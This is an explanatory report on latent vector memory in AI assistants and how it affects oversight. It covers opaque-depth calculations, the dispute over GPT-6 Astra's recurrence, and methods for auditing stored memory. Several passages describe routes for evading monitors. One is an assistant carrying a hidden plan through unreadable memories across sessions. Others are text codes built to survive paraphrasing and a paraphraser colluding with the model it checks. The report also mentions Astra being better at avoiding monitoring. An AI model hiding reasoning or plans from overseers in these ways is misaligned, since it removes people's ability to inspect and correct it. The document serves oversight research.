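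Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure a model's opaque depth by marking the points where people can read the content and counting the steps in the longest chain between two such points. In an ordinary language model, every token is readable, so the count starts again at each token. A model that reasons for thousands of words therefore has no more opaque depth than one forward pass. They calculate upper limits of 4,490 steps for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models and 11,662 for the largest. The true depths may be lower, because a shorter circuit might compute the same thing.

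### Which points count as readable

The result depends heavily on which points count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that choice to the person doing the calculation. They suggest two ways to decide. The first is to test whether people can use the content at a point to answer questions about the model's reasoning, including questions chosen to be hard. The second is to look at what training rewarded at that point. A latent memory might eventually pass the first test if translation tools became good enough.

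Sheffield and colleagues build on the second approach because they want a rule that people can apply before the model is trained. They count a point as readable if it is a natural-language-rooted node, which must meet three conditions. First, the model must have learned to produce its output there by imitating material that people understand, such as prose, code or images. Second, the output must use only the vocabulary learned this way, apart from a few markers with fixed meanings. Third, developers must not have changed the model so that it treats the output as another kind of data. As a safeguard, Sheffield and colleagues also rule out training that adjusts the output directly, as if it were a set of continuous numbers, to suit the later steps that use it.

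Written notes meet these conditions, even if ordinary training has turned the notes into shorthand. Memory vectors don't, because they can take values that match no word. New symbols invented for the model's own use wouldn't either, although people could copy them down.

The third condition closes a loophole. A developer could run a natural language autoencoder on each memory vector, save the English description, and turn it back into a vector when the assistant needs it. The memory file would then be in English, but Sheffield and colleagues would still count it as opaque if training had strongly optimised the descriptions for rebuilding vectors. If the descriptions were long enough for near-perfect reconstruction, the system would work just as if it had stored the vectors, and the words might no longer have their usual meaning. Anthropic's existing descriptions survived rewording fairly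 well, so the condition is a precaution against heavier training than today's tools have had.

### One hundred sessions with Dana's assistant

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d the length of an activation, S the number of tokens in context, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The logarithms come from adding up long lists of numbers, either within an activation or across positions, and the 17 covers smaller operations. Take 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, as in LLaMA-3-8B, with 131,072 tokens in context. Since 4,096 = 2¹² and 131,072 = 2¹⁷,

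depth ≈ 32 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 32 × 82 = 2,624

The formula assumes that every layer attends to the whole context, that each attention key has about 128 numbers, and that the part of each layer that processes each position separately expands the activation to four times its length.

Suppose the assistant works for 100 sessions. With text memory, the depth stays at 2,624 because each session starts from words. With latent memory, say the assistant reads the previous memory in each session, runs one forward pass, and writes new vectors that depend on the old ones. The path from the first memory to the last then never passes through a word, and its length is 100 × 2,624 = 262,400. The assistant may also write thousands of words in each session, but they don't shorten this path because it doesn't pass through them.

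Sheffield and colleagues give the rule for text memories and for chains of opaque memories. The middle two rows of the table use the same counting for designs that the researchers don't work through.

| What the assistant keeps over 100 sessions | Longest path that avoids words | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Written notes | One forward pass | 2,624 |
| One KV cache that grows with every session | One forward pass over a longer context | 2,848 |
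| Vectors made afresh from written notes | One pass to encode, one to read | 5,248 |
| Vectors made each time from the previous vectors | 100 forward passes | 262,400 |

Nobody can read a saved KV cache, but it barely changes the depth of computation a model can do without writing tokens. In a standard transformer, the keys and values stored at one layer affect only that layer and those above it. Information in the cache can't return to the first layer unless the model writes it as a token, so 100 sessions with one cache resemble a single, very long conversation. A memory vector, however, enters at the first layer, so its information passes through all the layers again.

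The length of the chain therefore depends on whether the system makes new vectors from old ones. AutoCompressor does, because it puts earlier summary vectors in the input when it makes later ones. ICAE and NextMem encode text, so their chains stay short as long as that text is in ordinary words. However, NextMem runs its encoder once for each vector, up to 15 times, so its encoding step alone would be deeper than the table assumes. A memory that fades old content and adds new content to it could have a short or a long chain. If the new content depends only on the latest text, 100 updates amount to one weighted sum of 100 items, which a circuit can add up in seven steps. If the new content also depends on the old memory, the chain is 100 passes long.

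Sheffield and colleagues calculate that no open-source model that reasons in words has a depth above 17,000. The assistant with chained vectors would exceed that in its seventh session. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that neither the model's size nor its context length limits the depth of a system with this kind of memory. Counting the system's writes to memory would give a limit, but they expect it to be too high to reassure anyone.

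These figures show only what the assistant could do. The total is 262,400 whether it uses chained vectors over 100 sessions to remember Dana's lunch orders or to plot. The assistant would also need training that taught it to continue its reasoning through the memory, and training a system to restore text provides little incentive to learn that.

Measuring depth also misses harms that need hardly any reasoning. A single vector could make the assistant put Dana's requests last, or hold medical details that she asked the company to delete. The depth would be low, but an auditor would still need to know what the memory contained.

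### Are slow loops less dangerous?

Sheffield and colleagues consider opaque memory concerning, but less so than latent reasoning that runs in a fast loop. A COCONUT-style model that takes 100 latent steps before answering reaches the same depth as an assistant that carries opaque memory through 100 sessions, but it does so within one answer, before anyone can intervene. With one session a day, the assistant would need more than three months, during which it would also write reasoning, send messages and take actions that people could see.

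They therefore discuss an alternative definition that would ignore opaque loops that run extremely slowly, for instance one step a day or a week, but their main definition doesn't make this exception. They call it scary to train a model to keep storing and fetching information that people can't understand.

The exception would have to depend on time, not on whether a developer calls something memory. An agent that started a new session every 14 minutes would complete 100 sessions in a day. Several agents that took turns updating a shared memory could also lengthen the chain quickly.

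Even for slow loops, the exception seems better suited to comparing model designs than to overseeing an assistant that works for months. Slowness gives people more chances to look, but that helps only if something they can see reveals the plan. In the permission example, the visible actions look like normal work until the last one, whereas written notes would have shown how they were connected.

### Could people read the vectors anyway?

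Unreadable memory is less of a concern for oversight if interpretability tools can recover most of what the vectors contain. The most encouraging evidence comes from the DiffusionGemma study, where researchers could usually interpret the vectors the model passes between steps, though those vectors stay close to word embeddings. Sheffield and colleagues think interpretability work is worthwhile, but they doubt it can fully replace reading a model's written reasoning and predict it will become less effective as models grow. A model that reasons extensively in vectors might follow several lines of thought at once, or use concepts that people have no words for.

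Activation verbalizers are better at identifying themes than details, so they suit this problem better than they suit finding Dana's allergy. If a verbalizer repeatedly described the assistant's memory as being about release permissions, that could be enough to start an investigation. But it would have to detect that theme even if the plan took up a small part of a memory full of ordinary work, and nobody has tested this on stored memory.

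There are also practical reasons to doubt that vectors will displace text. A company that replaces its model can give the new one the text notes it keeps for each customer, but vectors made for the old model might be useless to the new one. Text is easier to debug, and it works with an ordinary language model without new training. A model may also be better at revising its own notes in words, since it learned from text.

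A developer could avoid the problem of changing models by keeping the source text and encoding it again, which would also leave people something to read. But vectors built from earlier vectors over many sessions may have no complete source text. The speed advantage of vectors grows with the size of the collection, so companies whose assistants draw on years of history have the strongest reason to use them.

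The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit groups and universities. They were divided on whether latent reasoning will become dominant, according to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which announces the resulting report.

### What forecasters and government researchers expect

*AI 2027*, a scenario about how advanced AI might develop, treats latent reasoning and latent memory as parts of one breakthrough, which it calls "neuralese recurrence and memory" (quoted in *an idea for avoiding neuralese architectures*). Neuralese is a nickname for a model's internal vectors when it uses them in place of language. The scenario compares today's models to a person with short-term memory loss, who has to keep writing down thoughts to continue. With neuralese, a model could remember its thoughts directly and reason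 for longer without writing them down.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains why a forecast its author co-wrote treated storing memory as vectors as a step towards AIs that escape human monitoring. People could read a plan to hack websites in a written chain of thought, but not in a vector. Neither the forecast nor the explanation provides evidence that a model has hidden a plan this way.

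UK AISI's report *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) lists memory architectures among five sources of information for overseers, alongside behaviour, written reasoning, internal activations and training for honesty. In a summary of the report, Taylor writes that current systems store their memories in text, which supports oversight, but that future ones might use less interpretable formats such as vector memory. Taylor describes methods for examining a model's internals as promising, but too immature to make up for losses elsewhere. Companies have started to use simple probes in some products, but the more advanced tools are still experimental.

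The report advises developers to keep reasoning and memory in text where possible, and to keep logs that are good enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour. This advice is the institute's own, and not all of the interviewed experts endorse it. It doesn't depend on the argument about long plans, because an investigator who wants to know why the assistant released software on a Friday needs to know what it remembered that day, whether or not it was planning anything.

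### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, opaque depth became the subject of a public dispute about reasoning, not memory. Two days before OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the technology publication The Information reported that the model uses "recurrent depth", another name for looping text through the same layers. According to Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, the claim came from an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. Ryan Greenblatt, one of Sheffield's co-authors, said that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

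OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company cares deeply about being able to monitor written reasoning. He said that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", OpenAI's model from 2023. He didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence, and when Hashim asked for details, OpenAI referred him back to the same post. Pachocki also said that OpenAI is committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable, according to *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026).

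If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems, and calling it a neuralese model would be wrong. But outsiders can't check the figure, because OpenAI hasn't published the depth of Astra or GPT-4. Comparing Astra with GPT-4 may also understate how much deeper it is than the models it replaced. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been as shallow as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were.

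The evidence that Astra is harder to monitor is stronger than the evidence about why. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that Astra is better at avoiding monitoring. Sheffield and colleagues, citing OpenAI's documentation, write that people can learn substantially less from Astra's chain of thought than from earlier models'. They say the cause is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with a deeper architecture being a significant part of it. The looped-model experiments described earlier make this plausible, because extra loops made written reasoning less informative on some tasks, though not on most.

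Much of the alarm was about future use of the technique. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish report based on TechCrunch's coverage, describes Astra's use of it as limited for now. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, warned that OpenAI could increase the amount of recurrence until nobody could monitor the chain of thought. The article also cites a claim by The Information that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed the technique too.

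The dispute is about what happens within one forward pass, and these reports don't claim that Astra stores vectors between sessions. A promise about the depth of one pass would also do little to limit latent memory. Doubling the example model's depth would raise its depth over 100 sessions from 2,624 to 5,248 with text memory, and from 262,400 to 524,800 with chained vectors. A company could truthfully report that its model's depth is within a factor of two of an older model's while its assistant carries information through 100 unreadable memories in a row. Sheffield and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the whole system, including whatever an agent stores and later reads, and they want companies to publish the result.

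## Can memory be compact and still open to audit?

Memory vectors save input positions, not disk space, so developers can use them without giving up readable records. They can keep the source text on disk, search with vectors but retrieve readable text, or convert the vectors into English between sessions. All three give an overseer something to read, though the assistant doesn't always use that same text.

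### Keeping the source text

A developer can store the text of every note beside the vectors made from it and never put that text in the model's input. English averages about four characters per token, and a character takes one byte, so 1,000 tokens take up roughly 4 kilobytes. Sixteen memory vectors of 4,096 numbers, at two bytes (16 bits) per number, take up

16 × 4,096 × 2 = 131,072 bytes

or 131 kilobytes, so the text adds about 3%. The share varies with the form of the memory. The table assumes 16-bit numbers throughout.

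| What the system stores for 1,000 tokens | Size | Added by a text copy |
|---|---|---|
| One search vector of 2,560 numbers, as in Memorilla | 5 kB | 78% |
| 16 memory vectors of 4,096 numbers | 131 kB | 3% |
| One vector of 4,096 numbers for every four tokens | 2 MB | 0.2% |
| LLaMA-3-8B's full KV cache | 131 MB | 0.003% |

Even in the first row, the text copy takes up only 4 kilobytes, so saving disk space is a poor reason to discard it. Privacy is a better reason, because a thief can read a text copy immediately and the company has one more thing to delete if Dana asks. But decoders like NextMem's can recover text from some vectors, so discarding the text protects her less than it seems to.

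The copy shows what went into the encoder, but not what information the vectors contain. For example, Alice's source text described the peanut allergy, but NextMem's decoded version said there was no allergy.

A text copy lets an overseer check where a memory came from. If the encoder works from text alone, the overseer can encode the saved text again and compare the result with the stored vectors. A match shows that nothing from another conversation got into the memory. The system must record which encoder version made each memory, and the overseer must allow for small rounding differences between machines. If the vectors were built from earlier vectors, the overseer would have to replay every session from the first, which is possible only if the developer kept all the inputs.

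### Searching with vectors, answering from text

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Graph, Explicit Retrieval*, built a system called LatentGraphMem that uses vectors to find facts and text to pass them on. A small model reads a document in chunks and extracts up to 32 facts from each, in three parts, such as [Dana | allergic to | penicillin]. The system merges duplicates, keeps at most 150 facts, and computes a vector u for each one. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector v and scores every fact:

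score of fact i = vᵀ W uᵢ

W is a grid of weights that the system learned in training. The 30 facts with the highest scores go into the prompt as text, and an unchanged language model answers using only those facts and the question.

LatentGraphMem gives the answering model its memory as text, never as vectors. Anything the model learns from that memory must be in the 30 facts, so an overseer who reads them sees everything the memory told it. Nobody can read why the search ranked one fact above another, but the overseer can list the facts it left out. Extraction is the weak point because each part of a fact has a maximum length, so [Dana | forbids releases on | Friday] might be stored without the condition that the ban ends when the new tests are in place.

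With Qwen3-8B as the answering model, LatentGraphMem averaged 63.3% accuracy on three sets of questions. The same model scored 54.7% when it read the whole text and 54.6% with MemGen's unreadable memory vectors. The accuracy measure may exaggerate LatentGraphMem's advantage, though. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several passages, an ordinary text search scored 29.3% and LatentGraphMem 90.2%. When Zhang and colleagues instead measured word overlap with the correct answers, text search scored 63.9 and LatentGraphMem 71.2. By that measure, the model averaged 52.6 when it read the whole text, higher than the 49.7 it averaged with LatentGraphMem.

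The test documents averaged about 1,360 tokens, far less than months of conversation with a colleague. In a separate timing test on texts of 6,000 to 10,000 tokens, LatentGraphMem took 12 to 14 seconds per question and was slower than MemGen at four of the five lengths. Its advantage over MemGen is mainly that people can see the evidence. In the paper's one worked example, which asks about the release dates of two documentaries, LatentGraphMem retrieved both years, so a reader can check its answer to the comparison. MemGen answered wrongly and showed no evidence to check.

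### Decompression that doesn't produce words

*SeDeM* (Haghifam, Cong and Sun, 2026) also retrieves only the relevant part of a memory, but gives it to the answering model as vectors. It cuts a document into segments of 128 tokens and runs each segment separately through part of a model. It then averages the activations of each group of four neighbouring tokens and converts each average into a memory vector, so each segment becomes a block of 32 vectors. For each question, the system picks the most relevant blocks, usually between two and eight. A small network expands each vector in these blocks into four activations, and the system inserts them at a middle layer of the answering model.

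The researchers call this last step decompression, but it produces activations that the model can use, not text that people can read. The step greatly improves performance. On HotpotQA, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers scored 49.4 out of 100 for word overlap when the vectors were decompressed, compared with 30.1 for the better of two versions in which the model received the compressed vectors directly.

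In the main comparison on HotpotQA, SeDeM scored 58.3 and ICAE scored 38.0. Part of that gap comes from SeDeM's search, which was trained on labels showing which passages held the evidence. When both systems received only the right passages, SeDeM scored 65.0 and ICAE scored 60.0. A matched search that gave the model its passages as ordinary text scored 66.3, so the readable version also scored higher on this test. SeDeM's results got worse as documents grew, falling from 64% of the full-text score with 4,000 tokens of context to 46% with 16,000. Its main advantage was speed. The first word of an answer appeared after 80 milliseconds on average, compared with 196 for ICAE.

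SeDeM becomes much easier to audit if the developer keeps the source text. Each block comes from one known segment, so Dana's manager could use a log of the chosen blocks to read the passages the assistant received. Haghifam and colleagues also report that compressing many segments together gives exactly the same vectors as compressing them one at a time, which makes the re-encoding check practical. The manager still couldn't tell from the passages whether "penicillin" survived the averaging.

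An activation verbalizer might help with that, though nobody has tried it. Training pushes the expanded vectors towards converted versions of the activations that the original text produced, so they may resemble the vectors a verbalizer was trained on more than vectors that enter at the input do.

Neither paper tested whether people can read the memory. Zhang and colleagues base their claim that the memory is interpretable on its design and the documentary example. Haghifam and colleagues mention human evaluation only as a future way to judge the quality of answers. It would be easy to give people the 30 retrieved facts and ask them to predict the assistant's answer, and the result would show how much they can learn from the readable part.

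### Storing an autoencoder's description

A developer could also use a natural language autoencoder to describe the assistant's vectors in text, save only that text, and rebuild the vectors from it in the next session. Researchers have so far used these autoencoders to study activations, not to store memories.

This design is appealing because everything the assistant carries forward has to pass through text. But a confabulation could then change the memory itself. If the verbalizer falsely wrote that Dana works in Berlin, the reconstructor might build that claim into the vectors. The description would then match the memory even though the memory was false, and the assistant might act on it.

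Sheffield and colleagues object that text optimized to carry vectors may no longer mean what it appears to say. In the system they imagine, a developer describes vectors in text and rebuilds them from that text many times, then trains the whole system to succeed at tasks, so the words have to convey whatever helps the next step. The word "Friday" might then stand for a pattern of numbers that has nothing to do with Fridays.

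One reply is that developers haven't optimized today's autoencoders that far. Their descriptions capture 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, this share grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain takes several times as much training as the one before. A developer could stop early, while the words still have their ordinary meaning. But the assistant would then lose whatever the description misses, so the developer has a reason to continue training.

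A stronger reply is to have another model reword every description before the system saves it. Sheffield and colleagues discuss using a paraphraser on written reasoning to remove anything without a clear human meaning. For example, it might replace an unexplained 20-digit number with a random one. Rewording a chain of thought after every few steps would take a lot of compute, but a memory needs rewording only once per session.

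Even after a description is reworded, its meaning could still carry a code. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a developer could train a small model to turn any string of bits into sentences whose message survives rewording. A weak paraphraser might also miss a code, and a strong one might cooperate with the model it is supposed to check. With memory, an overseer can also check whether the sentences are true of the session. If a description keeps mentioning a sailing trip that nobody discussed, the trip is either made up or stands for something else, and the overseer shouldn't take it at face value either way.

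For Dana's three facts, this design has little advantage over a note that the assistant writes itself. The note needs about 20 tokens, while a description may need hundreds. The design makes more sense for memories that never had a source text.

### Planting facts and counting errors

Anthropic notes that nobody can directly check an explanation of an activation, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. An audit of stored memory can often avoid this problem by starting with known content, like the translator test suggested earlier. The auditor plants facts, and the system stores them the way it stores real ones.

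Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, planted codes such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" in users' messages. About 5.6 billion such codes are possible, so a model that repeats one almost certainly got it from memory. Their experiments used text memory, but the same test would work with vectors.

Testing with codes alone would give a distorted picture, however. When the system stored short lists of key facts instead of full messages, the researchers could extract only 29% of the codes from Google's Gemma 3 12B, down from 73%. Accuracy on ordinary questions about the user fell only from 57% to 52%. The summaries evidently dropped many codes that looked unimportant and kept most of the useful facts. An auditor should also plant facts like the ones that matter, such as an allergy to a rarely mentioned drug.

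Next, the auditor decodes the memories and calculates two error rates:

miss rate = planted facts missing from the decoded text ÷ all planted facts

false-addition rate = false statements in the decoded text ÷ all statements in it

Both are necessary because a decoder can improve on one while getting worse on the other. A decoder that lists every common drug allergy would rarely miss Dana's, but most of the allergies it listed would be false.

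Suppose the auditor checks 300 randomly chosen facts and finds no misses. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

For p = 1%, that comes to 4.9%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. The limit after n clean checks is about 3 ÷ n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks. One miss in 300 checks raises the limit to about 1.6%.

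If a company's assistants hold 30,000 facts about its staff, a limit of 1% still allows up to 300 to be missing. The calculation also assumes that the checks are independent, but checks on 300 facts from three long files are not, because a decoder that loses the end of a file loses every fact there.

The limit applies only to content like that in the sample. If one fact in 100 concerns a drug allergy, a random sample of 300 contains about three such facts, too few to test allergies. An auditor who cares about them needs a separate sample of 300 allergies, some of them near the end of long files, where NextMem got Alice's wrong. For memory that the assistant builds up over many sessions, the planted facts also have to go through the same number of updates as the real ones.

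### Changing one fact

Decoding shows what someone can recover from the memory, but not whether the assistant uses it. To test this, the auditor changes Dana's preference from email to phone, as in the test suggested for translators, and checks that only this part of the assistant's behaviour changes. For comparison, the auditor also re-encodes the unchanged note and repeats the tasks.

How someone makes the change depends on the design. In SeDeM, re-encoding the corrected text replaces the 32 vectors for one segment, provided the edit doesn't shift the text in later segments. In LatentGraphMem, they have to change both the written fact and its search vector. If the old vector remains, searches may still match the fact by its old meaning. With an autoencoder's description, they can edit the sentence directly, but the closest existing experiment, the edited rhyme, worked only about half the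 time.

### Deleting one fact

The last step is to delete a planted fact and try to get it back. Chen and colleagues asked for the deleted code directly, asked what the assistant remembered about the user, and posed as developers who wanted a printout of the memory. The table shows the share of codes they recovered after different kinds of deletion.

| What the system deletes | Gemma, full messages | Gemma, key facts | GPT-4o-mini, full messages | GPT-4o-mini, key facts |
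|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 21% | 70% | 20% |
| The code in the original message only | 0% | 21% | 0% | 22% |
| The code in the original and in everything derived from it | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the assistant worked from summaries, deleting the original message did not reduce recovery of the code, because the code was still in the summary. Rewriting the summary from the cleaned messages, deleting the summary, or replacing the code with a marker each reduced recovery to zero. These tests used 50 conversation histories, so by the calculation above, a result of zero only puts the true rate below about 6%. If each history's three codes count as independent checks, the limit is about 2%.

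A failed request doesn't prove that the fact is gone. GPT-4o-mini never revealed a code to someone posing as a developer, even when a direct question could extract it from memory, because the model had learned to refuse requests of that kind. The auditor should therefore also try every request before the deletion, and count only those that worked then. The summaries had already lost most of the codes by that point, so a test without this baseline would have wrongly attributed their absence to the deletion.

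Chen and colleagues didn't test search vectors or caches, and list both as future work. With latent memory, an auditor would also decode the remaining vectors, try to invert any search vectors, and reload saved caches. If the system blends all its notes into one block, the only sure way to delete the note about Dana's allergy is to rebuild the block from the other texts, which again requires someone to have kept them. The auditor should test behaviour as well as recall, because after someone deletes the Friday rule, the assistant may say it has no record of the rule and still postpone a Friday release.

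The text copy has to go as well, but only after these tests, because it is the auditor's record of what to look for.
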